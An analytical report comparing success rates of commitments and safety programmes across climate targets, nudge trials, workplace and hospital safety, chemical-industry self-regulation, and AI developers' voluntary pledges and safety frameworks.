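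Firms in countries that required environmental disclosure achieved a smaller share of their targets, because more of their targets disappeared. Firms under pressure may have preferred dropping a target to missing it, or firms elsewhere may have overstated their success. If the first explanation is right, stricter reporting can lead firms to withdraw targets they would otherwise miss, so assessors should watch withdrawn targets most closely where companies face the most scrutiny.

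### Targets that aren't yet due

More recent data suggest that many companies are not on track to meet their current emissions targets. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello) presents 2026 figures from the Conference Board, a business research organisation, on large US companies in the S&P 500. Among those with a target for direct emissions (Scope 1), 58% reported that these emissions were flat or rising between 2021 and 2025. The share was 40% for Scope 2 targets and 62% for targets on emissions from suppliers and customers (Scope 3).

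The Conference Board calls these targets "at-risk" and notes that the figures don't prove a company will miss its target. A company may have made most of its cuts before 2021, or may plan to close a large plant just before the deadline. A company whose emissions are falling may still miss its target if they fall too slowly. It would therefore be wrong to subtract 58% from 100% and report a 42% success rate.

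Whether a company meets an emissions pledge can also depend on the accounting method. Companies can calculate Scope 2 emissions from the local grid's average emissions rate or from the electricity contracts and renewable energy certificates they buy. Between 2021 and 2025, the median S&P 500 company's Scope 2 emissions fell by about 39% under the first method and 59% under the second. A company that had promised to halve its Scope 2 emissions could therefore pass or fail depending on the method, which its promise may not have specified.

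### Published trials and complete sets of trials

Nudges are one of the few kinds of programme with a complete record of randomised trials, which measure a programme's effect. A nudge changes how an organisation presents a choice, without removing options or significantly changing financial incentives. For example, a US government team rewrote an email reminding members of the armed forces to re-enrol in a savings plan, and compared its results with those of the usual email.

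*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares nudge trials published in academic journals with 126 randomised trials, covering 23 million people, run by two units that test nudges for federal and local government in the US. The average nudge raised the share of people who took the desired action by 8.7 percentage points in the published trials and by 1.4 points in the two units' trials.

The units had recorded every trial they ran, whatever the result, whereas academic journals contain only the trials that researchers wrote up and editors accepted. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that this selection, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap, or roughly 5 of the 7.3 points.

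Selecting results for statistical significance can greatly inflate the average published effect. The working-paper version of *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) reports that the typical published nudge had 484 people in its treatment group and 80% power to detect an effect of about 6.3 points. This implies a standard error of 6.3 ÷ 2.8 = 2.25 points, so an estimate must be at least 1.96 × 2.25 = 4.4 points to be statistically significant.

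Suppose the true effect is 1.4 points in every trial. About one trial in eleven would reach 4.4 points by luck, and the estimates in those trials would average about 5.5. If journals published only those trials, the published results would be consistent but would exaggerate the effect about fourfold, even if every researcher had reported their trial honestly.

Large trials mostly avoid this problem. The units' typical treatment group had about 10,000 people, enough to detect an effect of 0.8 points. A true effect of 1.4 points would nearly always be significant in a trial that size, so publishing only significant results would change the average very little. As a partial check, the *Supplement to "RCTs to Scale"* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) reports that researchers had written up only 16 of the 126 unit trials as academic papers, and that the average effect in those 16 was 1.0 point, no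 higher than in the full set.

Selection explains only part of the gap. More than a quarter of the published nudges involved in-person contact, compared with under 1% of the units' nudges, which mostly used emails, letters and postcards. Staff at the units also said that institutional constraints had kept their trials further from the design they wanted. The published nudges may therefore have been somewhat more effective, and such differences account for most of the remaining gap.

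In the working paper, 54% of the published nudges produced a statistically significant improvement, compared with 48% of the units' nudges, although the average effect differed sixfold. The success rates are close because the units' large trials could detect small benefits that a typical published trial would have missed. An assessor who compared only these rates would wrongly conclude that selective publication hardly mattered.

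The published rate also depends on the unit of counting. Many trials tested several nudges at once, and a paper can look like a success with only one significant result. The success rate is 88% by paper (23 of 26 had at least one significant result) but 54% by nudge. Harmful results were also missing from the published papers, where none of the 74 nudges made things significantly worse, compared with 14 of the units' 243.

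People who know a field mainly through its publications can pick up the same bias. DellaVigna and Linos asked researchers and others to predict the average effect of nudge units' interventions before seeing the results. The median forecast was 4 points, nearly three times the actual figure. People who worked in nudge units were much closer, with a median of just under 2 points.

A published success rate is therefore most useful when someone listed all the programmes before knowing how they turned out. An AI developer that wrote up only the safeguards that performed well would create the same bias as the journals. An assessor can't correct for this by dividing every published effect by six, because the bias depends on how large the trials were and how many results stayed unpublished.

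### The rates compared

The table leaves out the Conference Board's figures because those targets aren't yet due. The climate rows measure delivery, the nudge rows measure effect, and the surveys and essays mix the two.

| Class | Number of cases | Definition of success | Rate | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All organisational change (the "70% fail" claim) | No count | None agreed | Unknown | Writers repeat one another's estimates |
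| Corporate transformations, McKinsey | 1,034 respondents in 2021, according to StrategyU | Respondent says performance improved and the improvement lasted | Under a third | Participants judge their own company from memory |
| Workplace changes, Jones and colleagues | 200 essays | Writer considers the change successful | 72.5% | Writers choose both the case and the definition |
| 2020 climate targets, all firms, Jiang and colleagues | 1,041 firms | Firm reports that it met its target | 61% | Firms report on themselves |
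| 2020 climate targets, known outcomes only | 721 firms | Same | 88% | Leaves out the 320 firms whose targets disappeared |
| Nudges in published trials, DellaVigna and Linos | 74 nudges in 26 trials | Statistically significant improvement | 54% (average effect 8.7 points) | Researchers and journals favour significant results |
| Nudges in all trials by two government units, DellaVigna and Linos | 243 nudges in 126 trials | Same | 48% (average effect 1.4 points) | Large samples make even small effects count as successes |

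## How often safety programmes in other industries reduce harm

Factories, hospitals and chemical plants have run safety programmes for decades. Many have also counted injuries, infections or emissions, so researchers can check whether the programmes reduced harm as well as whether organisations did what they promised. The results vary widely. Some changes cut injuries by more than two-thirds, while members of one well-known chemical industry scheme improved more slowly than firms that never joined.

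### A hundred studies of workplace accidents

*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) covers more kinds of workplace programme than any earlier review. It is a review for the Campbell Collaboration, which produces systematic reviews of social programmes. It includes 100 studies from a search up to July 2015, which tested 120 interventions. Sixteen of the studies were randomised trials, 30 were controlled before-and-after studies and 54 took repeated measurements over time. The review excludes another 85 studies that followed only a single group.

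The table gives their main results as odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. An odds ratio of 0.72 means the odds of injury were 28% lower with the programme than without it, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. Each figure in the randomised column comes from a single trial.

| Type of measure | Follow-up | Randomised trial | Controlled before-and-after studies |
|---|---|---|---|
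| Engineering changes | Up to 1 year | 0.72 (0.29–1.83) | 0.28 (0.10–0.75) |
| Combined measures for individuals and the organisation | Up to 1 year | 0.88 (0.67–1.17) | 0.62 (0.40–0.96) |
| Group discussion and counselling | 1 to 3 years | 0.52 (0.29–0.93) | 0.53 (0.36–0.77) |
| Inspection and enforcement | 1 to 3 years | 0.99 (0.89–1.10) | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) |
| Teaching | Up to 1 year | – | 0.90 (0.56–1.46) |
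| Physical training | Up to 1 year | – | 1.04 (0.75–1.44) |

The reviewers rank engineering changes highest, especially those that protect workers without anyone having to decide to use them. For example, two hospitals introduced safer needles, trained their staff and then removed the old needles. Needle injuries fell by 80% in one and 51% in the other. A third hospital, in Texas, kept the old needles available, and its injuries fell by only 22%.

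Some logging companies in West Virginia replaced chainsaws with tree-cutting machines for part of the work, and their odds of injury fell by 73% compared with the rest of the industry. A separate state initiative gave company representatives eight hours of training, followed by site visits and incentives. Its estimated effect on injuries was zero (odds ratio 1.00), but the interval (0.44 to 2.27) is too wide to rule out a large effect in either direction.

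Dyreborg and colleagues give no overall share of interventions that worked, but their descriptions allow a rough count for some types. Ten of the 13 engineering changes with reported injury ratios show a statistically significant reduction in injuries, compared with none of the five teaching programmes.

Even the ten successes should be interpreted cautiously. At one community hospital, injuries from lifting patients fell by 44% after the hospital bought mobile lifts, but staff hardly used them. The hospital had also started charging each clinical unit for its own work injuries, and the reviewers think this probably discouraged staff from reporting injuries.

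### Training, discussion and safety climate

Training workers isn't useless, and employers often have a legal duty to do it. The reviewers' conclusion is that it shouldn't be expected to reduce injuries by itself. A Swedish telephone company tested several approaches on different groups of its drivers, which makes them easier to compare than programmes from different industries:

| What the drivers got | Odds ratio for road accidents |
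|---|---|
| Three one-hour group discussions | 0.53 (0.36–0.77) |
| Nearly eight hours of practical driver training | 0.60 (0.43–0.83) |
| A group bonus that shrank with each accident | 0.72 (0.53–0.96) |
| A safety campaign with films and pamphlets | 1.39 (0.96–2.01) |

The practical training worked, but the campaign apparently didn't. The discussion groups also improved, though talking may not have been the only cause, because the company had promised to act on their suggestions. Drivers in the bonus scheme may simply have reported fewer of their accidents, since each group started with a pot of money and lost some of it whenever a member caused an accident.

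Some programmes try to change the "safety climate", meaning how much priority employees believe their workplace gives to safety. They usually coach supervisors or give teams feedback. In one factory, this cut minor injuries by 75%, but none of the other better-quality studies counted injuries. Another study coached managers at six small metalworking firms and surveyed staff about safety. Six of the eight survey measures improved at these firms, compared with seven at the comparison firms. A review of such programmes found limited evidence of a small to moderate effect.

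*In Search of Concrete Outcomes* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2020) reports more positive results for education than the Campbell review. It covers 35 studies that measured injuries, and 17 (49%) found a significant reduction. Most of those 17 programmes combined education with other measures or went beyond lectures, so the two reviews disagree only slightly. Among the studies that Li and colleagues considered sound enough to discuss, seven of 11 in manufacturing found a significant reduction, compared with one of seven in construction.

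### How far to trust the Campbell figures

Dyreborg and colleagues judged the evidence to be high quality for 38 of the 120 interventions and low quality for 50. In a quarter of the studies, they saw a high risk that the employer hadn't properly delivered the programme or that workers hadn't adopted it. A poor result in one of these studies may reflect poor implementation rather than an ineffective programme.

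There were also too few studies of each type to assess publication bias. This matters because published trials of nudges showed an average effect six times as large as the complete set. Nobody knows whether workplace safety research has a similar gap, but any correction would probably make the figures in the table less favourable.

Only 3% of the interventions were evaluated on fatal accidents alone, so the review mostly covers injuries such as cuts, needlesticks and strained backs. According to the review, even all the deaths from one cause in the United States over a decade can be too few for a reliable test.

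### Laws, inspections and penalties

A safety law can only work as well as the measure it requires. A US law that made hospitals adopt safer needles cut the odds of needle injuries by 32%. There was no convincing evidence that a federal rule requiring training in surface mines reduced injuries. Permanently disabling injuries fell after the rule took effect, but less severe injuries didn't follow the same pattern, so the reviewers didn't attribute the fall to the rule.

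Inspections have more consistent results than laws, though the effects are small. In Ontario, researchers randomly assigned manufacturing firms to an inspection, advice from a safety consultant or neither. The odds ratio for inspection was 0.99 (interval 0.90 to 1.09). The trial measured the effect of one more visit. It can't show what would happen if the province had no inspectors, because firms in the control group knew an inspector could still turn up.

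In *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health*, Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026) pooled 12 publications and found a much larger figure, a 25% lower risk of injury in inspected workplaces (95% confidence interval 3% to 43%). Most of the publications were observational, and the researchers did not assess risk of bias or publication bias.

The results also varied enormously between studies. I², a measure of this variation, was 99%, which means that chance explains almost none of it. The usual statistical model then gives a small study nearly as much weight as a large one, so a few extreme results can change the average a lot.

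The two most recent publications, pooled separately, show a smaller effect, an 11% lower risk (4% to 17%). One of them is the study of US federal inspections that used the regulator's lottery records. Along with the 9% found in California and the 5% in the Campbell review's controlled studies, this result makes a reduction of 5% to 11% more believable than one of 25%. Even a small reduction can be worthwhile, because an inspectorate reaches thousands of workplaces.

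Inspectors seem to achieve more when they can impose a serious penalty. Schubert and colleagues cite studies in which high fines improved safety and low ones didn't, and others in which inspections that ended in a formal order worked better than those that didn't. These comparisons aren't entirely fair, since inspectors may issue orders mainly to firms that ignored an earlier letter, and those firms may have had more room to improve.

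Employers can enforce rules as well. A metalworking company in Norway made eye protection compulsory and dismissed workers who still didn't wear it after two warnings. This largely removed the individual choice that protective glasses normally depend on. Eye injuries fell from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours and stayed low for ten years. The study had no control group, but a bad year beforehand is unlikely to explain a 93% fall that lasted a decade.

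Penalties can also shift violations from one place to another. In one US study, companies caught breaking safety rules in one state later committed fewer violations there but more in other states. The effect of inspections may also depend on firm size. Another study found that after inspections, repeat violations became less common at firms with at least 250 employees and more common at firms with 20 or fewer.

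Schubert and colleagues also looked at whether inspections make firms follow the rules. The risk of non-compliance was 32% lower in inspected workplaces, but the interval ran from a 55% reduction to a 1% increase. The evidence covers only government inspectors because accident insurers, whose inspections are common in Germany, declined to provide reports, citing data protection.

### Safety management systems

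Many companies organise their safety work through a management system, a set of linked procedures for setting policy, assessing risks, assigning responsibility and checking results. Vitrano and Micheli note that experts disagree on exactly what counts as one. Some systems are compulsory, such as those required by a European Union directive, and others are voluntary, such as those that follow the international standard ISO 45001.

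There is little evidence on whether safety management systems prevent injuries. Dyreborg and colleagues found only two studies of administrative controls, the category that includes management systems, and neither tested a complete system.

The other half of the Ontario trial is the closest thing to a randomised test. Consultants offered firms a review of their safety practices, help with writing a safety plan, and training. The odds ratio for injuries was 1.05, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.20. The offer of advice made no detectable difference, although an 8% reduction is possible. Firms could also decide how much of the advice to take.

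Safety management systems may reduce harm more when an outsider has to certify them. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, studied US workplaces certified under OHSAS 18001, the predecessor of ISO 45001. They estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%. Safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, and the estimate adjusts for this.

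### Hospitals that improved without the programme

The Safer Patients Initiative was a large British programme that tried to make whole hospitals safer. The Health Foundation, a charity, paid for it. Hospitals worked on leadership and culture, and on specific tasks such as monitoring patients whose condition might get worse.

*Large scale organisational intervention to improve patient safety in four UK hospitals* (Benning, Ghaleb and colleagues, 2011) compared the programme's first four hospitals with 18 control hospitals. One measure was whether staff recorded a patient's breathing rate between six and 12 hours after admission, because a change in breathing is often an early sign of trouble. The share of patients with a recorded rate rose from 37% to 78% in the programme's hospitals and from 40% to 69% in the control hospitals. About 29 points of the 41-point improvement would therefore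 probably have happened without the programme, which leaves about 12 points attributable to it.

In a companion paper, *Multiple component patient safety intervention in English hospitals*, Benning and colleagues compared the nine hospitals in the programme's second phase with nine matched controls. Much of the care improved. Staff recorded breathing rates more often at six and 12 hours, and they used more soap and alcohol hand rub. Infections with MRSA and *Clostridium difficile*, two bacteria that spread in hospitals, both fell. The share of pneumonia patients whose illness staff formally scored for severity rose from 2% to 42%.

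But the control hospitals also improved on all of these, and the programme's hospitals did not improve significantly more on any of them. Even the pneumonia scores, which rose only from 2% to 21% in the control hospitals, came from too few patients to show a reliable difference.

The exception was the death rate among the medical patients whose notes the researchers reviewed. It fell from 10.3% to 6.1% in the programme's hospitals and rose from 17.3% to 21.4% in the others. Better care couldn't account for a gap that size, because reviewers judged fewer than 8% of the deaths to have been avoidable. The two groups of patients had also differed greatly from the start.

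The researchers' main explanation is that the whole National Health Service was improving. The government was running campaigns on infection and patient safety, some using similar methods, and doctors increasingly agreed about what good care required. If the control hospitals were already using many of the same methods, the study shows that paying for a special programme on top added little. It doesn't show that the methods are useless.

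### Michigan and its English repetition

A programme in Michigan had one of the most celebrated results in patient safety. It aimed to prevent bloodstream infections from central lines, which are tubes placed in a large vein. Staff in intensive care units followed five steps: they washed their hands, covered the patient and themselves with sterile barriers, cleaned the skin with chlorhexidine, avoided the vein in the groin where possible, and removed lines that the patient no longer needed. Nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step. The units also worked on teamwork and communication.

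*An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) reported data from 103 intensive care units. The average infection rate fell 82% within 18 months, from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use. The median rate fell from 2.7 to zero.

England then tried to repeat this in a national programme called Matching Michigan. *"Matching Michigan"* (Bion, Richardson and colleagues, 2013) followed 215 intensive care units, which joined the programme in stages. In adult units, the infection rate fell by 60%, from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter days.

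Bion and colleagues concluded that this fall in infections was probably part of a wider improvement across English hospitals. Because units joined at different times, the researchers could test whether the training made a difference. Infections did not fall faster once a unit had received it. Infections that patients had picked up before they reached intensive care also fell, which training for intensive care staff could hardly have caused.

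Several things could explain why the two programmes seem so different. English units started with about half as many infections as Michigan's, so they had less room to improve, and both programmes ended at almost the same rate. Earlier government campaigns had already introduced some of the five steps in England. Staff may also have responded differently. For *Explaining Matching Michigan*, Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013) observed English units and interviewed their staff. Many of them saw the programme as imposed from above, whereas clinicians and the state's hospital association had led Michigan's.

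The studies differed in design as much as the programmes differed from each other. The study by Pronovost and colleagues had no control group. If the English study had used the same design, it would have credited its programme with a 60% reduction in harm.

*Impact of a statewide intensive care unit quality improvement initiative* (Lipitz-Snyderman et al., 2011) provides some separate evidence that Michigan's programme worked. It compared deaths among older intensive care patients in Michigan with deaths in neighbouring states. By the second year after the programme began, the odds of death had fallen by 24% in Michigan and by 16% in the other states. The programme may therefore have saved lives, but the odds fell two-thirds as much in states that didn't have it.

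### Responsible Care

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US chemical industry's trade association responded in 1988 by launching Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, process safety and emergency planning. Every member had to commit to the codes, but no outside auditor checked whether members followed them, and the association didn't expel firms that fell short.

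*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared toxic emissions from about 3,600 US chemical facilities between 1987 and 1996 with the emissions expected for each facility's size and industry. Members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members.

Members were also dirtier to begin with, which makes the result more striking, because a dirty plant can usually cut its emissions more cheaply than a clean one. King and Lenox argue that a scheme without sanctions attracts firms that want the reputation without the expense, and that these firms then benefit from the good name of members that do make an effort.

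Later studies of the scheme found both worse and better results. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used data up to 2001 and estimated that joining raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the scheme. But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that joining cut the likelihood of accidents by 69%.

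Both results could be right. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and gets into the news, so managers have good reason to prevent one even without audits. Routine emissions cost the company little, and few people notice them. On this reading, a voluntary code works best where it helps firms do what is already in their interest. However, both estimates rely on statistical methods to separate the effect of joining from existing differences between firms that join and firms that don't, and no randomised trial has confirmed them.

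Researchers most often suggest audits and sanctions as the conditions for a voluntary scheme to work. *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compared four trade association programmes and found that a credible threat of expulsion helped keep out firms that only wanted the label. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied ISO 14001, a voluntary environmental standard that requires an outside audit. Certified facilities in the US reduced their emissions faster than others, although the standard doesn't require them to publish the audit.

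The chemical association began to require outside certification in the 2000s. The studies of Responsible Care use data that end in 2001 or earlier, so they describe the scheme without audits and can't show whether the audits helped.

### Patterns by type of measure and study design

An average of all these results would depend mostly on which programmes it included. Knowing what kind of measure a programme uses allows a much better first guess at its effect. Physical changes that protect people automatically usually reduce injuries, while lectures alone usually don't. Inspections help a little, and probably more when they can lead to a serious penalty. Voluntary codes have a mixed record, with better results where outsiders check them.

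The results may also depend on how researchers measured success. In the Campbell review, four types of safety measure were studied in both a randomised trial and controlled before-and-after studies. The trial found a smaller effect for three of them and an almost identical effect for counselling. But single trials are weak evidence, and the one on engineering changes was so imprecise that it did not rule out a very large benefit.

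The second phase of the Safer Patients Initiative is a cleaner example, because the programme and the hospitals stay the same and only the study design changes. Seven of the measures described above improved: breathing rates at six hours and at 12 hours, pneumonia scores, soap, hand rub and the two infections. In a simple before-and-after study of the nine hospitals, all seven would have counted as successes for the programme. When the nine control hospitals are included, none of the seven shows a significant benefit from the programme.

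Stricter studies don't always show lower success rates. In Li and colleagues' review of safety education, four of eight randomised trials found a significant reduction in injuries, compared with four of six controlled before-and-after studies and five of 14 studies without a control group. The review didn't count a study as a success if it never reported whether its results were statistically significant. Marking down every uncontrolled result by a fixed amount, on the assumption that weak studies always overstate a programme's effect, would have made this comparison worse.

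## What has been counted for AI developers so far

AI developers have no equivalent of the hundred workplace studies in the Campbell review. Researchers have mostly checked whether companies can show that they kept their promises, or graded the companies' published policies. Since July 2026, there have also been counts of one kind of failure, in which a model under test gets into somebody else's computers.

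### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed a year later. The companies promised, among other things, to red-team their models, protect the weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish what their models can and can't do.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the main count of how often AI developers have delivered on their commitments. The commitments were too vague to score as written, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. They then looked for public evidence from each of the 16 companies up to the end of 2024.

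The 16 companies earned 252 of the 480 possible points, an average of 52.5%. The published abstract gives 52%, and the text of another version gives 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged about 40%.

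A zero means that the researchers found no public proof that a company kept its promise. A company could keep a promise privately and still get a zero, which matters most for the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The abstract gives the average for that commitment as 17%, but the body of one version gives 22.9%. The lower figure fits the individual results, because three companies met two of the three indicators and two met one, which makes 8 points out of 48, or about 17%.

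Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, so more of them probably protect their weights than these scores suggest. But at least one company had provided public evidence for each of the three indicators, so the others could probably say more than they do.

Other points were easy to earn. Fourteen companies got full marks for helping people recognise AI-generated images and sound, many of them because they don't make models that produce either. Without the four indicators for that commitment, the average score falls to about 46%. All 16 companies got a point for belonging to a forum for sharing information, because they had joined the same government consortium.

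Wang and colleagues had to decide what the vague promises required. To get the point for "empowering" trust and safety teams, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or some authority. Only Google and Inflection passed. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, but a stricter scorer could reasonably have withheld it because the encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

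Two of the researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. If each gave a point about half the time, they would have agreed on about half the scores by chance. Cohen's kappa would then be (0.756 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.51, which is moderate agreement. The whole team settled the remaining quarter of the scores by discussion.

Scoring whole aims instead of parts also changes the result a lot here. The companies delivered about half of the parts, but none delivered all 30, so the share of companies that delivered everything they promised is zero.

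It is also unclear whether the commitments applied to every company that signed them. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that signed it but never built such a model could argue that it had nothing to deliver.

These figures don't show what the companies would have done without the commitments, because the study has no scores from before the companies signed and includes no companies that refused to sign. All 16 published their models' capabilities, but companies that sell models do that anyway. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the researchers suspect that their existing business practices already suited the commitments better than those of later signatories. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, partly to show whether the commitments changed anything.

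### Sending a report instead of reading a policy

Assessors can sometimes test a promise directly. One White House commitment was to encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities. Wang and colleagues checked whether each company offered a bounty or prize and whether its existing bounty scheme covered AI. Companies scored 34% on average, and eight scored zero.

In 2024, outside testers instead sent companies test vulnerability reports. This shows whether the reporting address works, whether anybody answers, and whether that person understands that a jailbreak is a vulnerability. The results can differ from the check on documents, because a company with an excellent policy might not read its inbox, and one with no published policy might have a helpful security team.

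The method tests only one promise, and a company might reasonably give a trivial report low priority. A handful of reports also gives an imprecise result. If a company answers eight out of ten in time, the 95% confidence interval for its true response rate runs from about 44% to 97%. A better test would be to send reports of varying seriousness at random times over several months and compare the response times with the deadline in the company's policy.

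### Grades for written policies

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, scored twelve frontier safety frameworks in December 2025. Its report, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, uses 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI had 33% and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%.

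SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion. So companies could write much stronger frameworks using only what their competitors have already published, although even the combined version would fall well short of SaferAI's standard.

These percentages are grades for documents, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean that it keeps a third of its promises. A company that promised very little and did all of it would score badly. A promise can also raise a framework's score even if the company breaks it. xAI committed in its framework to share its evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

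SaferAI gives higher scores for firm wording, which helps to explain why Meta (21%) finished just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%). A rival rating, AI Lab Watch, also covered what companies do outside their frameworks and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI mostly checks whether a provision exists rather than how good it is, so a company can score well with a clearly written threshold that is too high to identify a dangerous model. SaferAI discloses that it helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Its score for Anthropic is based on a version of the policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

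The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. Its summer edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators, including safety benchmarks, military work, whistleblower protection and lobbying. Seven outside experts read the evidence the institute had collected up to 3 June and awarded letter grades. Anthropic got a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a D+ for its plans for existential safety, meaning control of future systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

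The experts could weight each indicator as they liked. This let them use their judgement, but it also means nobody else can calculate a company's grade from the evidence. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. Letter grades can also make a small change look large. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but its average was 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3.

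The five companies that answered the institute's questionnaire took the top five places. They may be more responsible companies, but answering also gives the experts more to credit, and the index counts answering as a separate indicator.

A company could also question the choice of judges. The institute says it chose people without conflicts of interest, but one of them founded Encode, an advocacy group whose general counsel has publicly asked whether OpenAI followed its own framework. Founding Encode doesn't make her grades wrong, and the other judges' grades reduce the effect of any bias.

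Five of the companies appear in both ratings, and four of those also signed the White House commitments:

| Company | White House indicators with public proof, Wang and colleagues | Quality of written framework, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C (2.28) |
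| Google (DeepMind) | 77% | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F (0.65) |

The three rankings are similar, but they aren't independent of each other. The Future of Life Institute assessed frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence, although the institute's own experts gave the grades. All three assessments also depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, so a company that documents its work well has an advantage in all of them.

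### The Seoul deadline

The promise that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 is easier to score. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Sixteen companies signed initially and four joined later.

SaferAI counted 12 of the 20 signatories (60%) as having published a framework by the time of its assessment. It named six that hadn't: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung appear on neither list. If an assessor accepted other documents from those two as frameworks, the rate would rise to 70%.

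Ten of the original 16 signatories (63%) are on SaferAI's list. The other two of the twelve frameworks are from Magic and NVIDIA, which signed later, so it would be a mistake to divide twelve by 16 and report 75%.

These rates also include frameworks that companies finished after the deadline. In February 2025, xAI had only a draft, which set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. It then released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyberattack skills. The final version, published in August, removed the thresholds. A scorer who recorded only that xAI had published a framework would miss all of this.

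The missing companies were more than a few months late. In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) to publish a full framework.

The pledge can't have caused all twelve frameworks, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published one before the Seoul summit began. The other nine companies published theirs after signing, but some might have done so anyway, because they also faced pressure from customers, investors and the prospect of future laws.

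### Superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team aimed to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. OpenAI said that over those four years it would devote to the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023.

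The team published research, including a paper in December 2023 on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. But Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. OpenAI said it would spread the work across its other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

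That month, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to 20%, and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for more. Fortune relied on unnamed sources, so outsiders can't check the account in detail, but it fits what Leike said under his own name.

The computing pledge would have been hard to score even with OpenAI's records. It could mean that the team would have the use of a fifth of the 2023 computers throughout the four years. It could also mean a fixed total that OpenAI might provide mostly in the final year, in which case a team with very little after ten months wouldn't yet prove a breach. And 20% of what a company had in 2023 soon becomes a small share of the whole. If OpenAI's computing power grew fivefold, the pledge would cover only 4% of it. (The fivefold growth is invented.)

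OpenAI withdrew both parts of the aim by closing the programme meant to deliver them. Both were due in July 2027, so neither can count as missed. Other OpenAI teams may still make progress on the same problems, but nobody is now publicly responsible for solving them by that date.

### The dropped pause pledge

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pausing training or delaying a release whenever its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. The third version, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to pause.

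Anthropic gave several reasons. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it harder to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in regulation. Any company might also need government help with some of the strongest safeguards, such as protecting model weights from the best-resourced states.

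The experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute called such changes a "moving goalpost". The institute asked Anthropic to restore the commitment and found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped similar pledges.

The critics' best argument is that a promise to pause matters most when rivals won't pause. If three companies each agree to stop only when the other two do, all three can keep their word without ever stopping. The Future of Life Institute notes that in the first half of 2026, companies that called for a pause always set this kind of condition and never specified what would trigger a pause or who would decide. SaferAI makes the related point in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that companies which measure their risk against competitors' could all lower their standards together.

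Anthropic's argument is strong if a pause by one company would change only who leads, but weaker if it would buy time, embarrass competitors or prompt governments to act. The disagreement is mostly about how others would respond to a long pause by a leading developer, because nobody has good evidence on this.

A conditional pledge like this one is also difficult to score. Until a model's capabilities exceed what its safeguards can handle, the company keeps the pledge by doing nothing, so years of compliance are no evidence that it would stop when it had to. Anthropic removed the commitment before outsiders could see a clear test of it, so the pledge counts as withdrawn.

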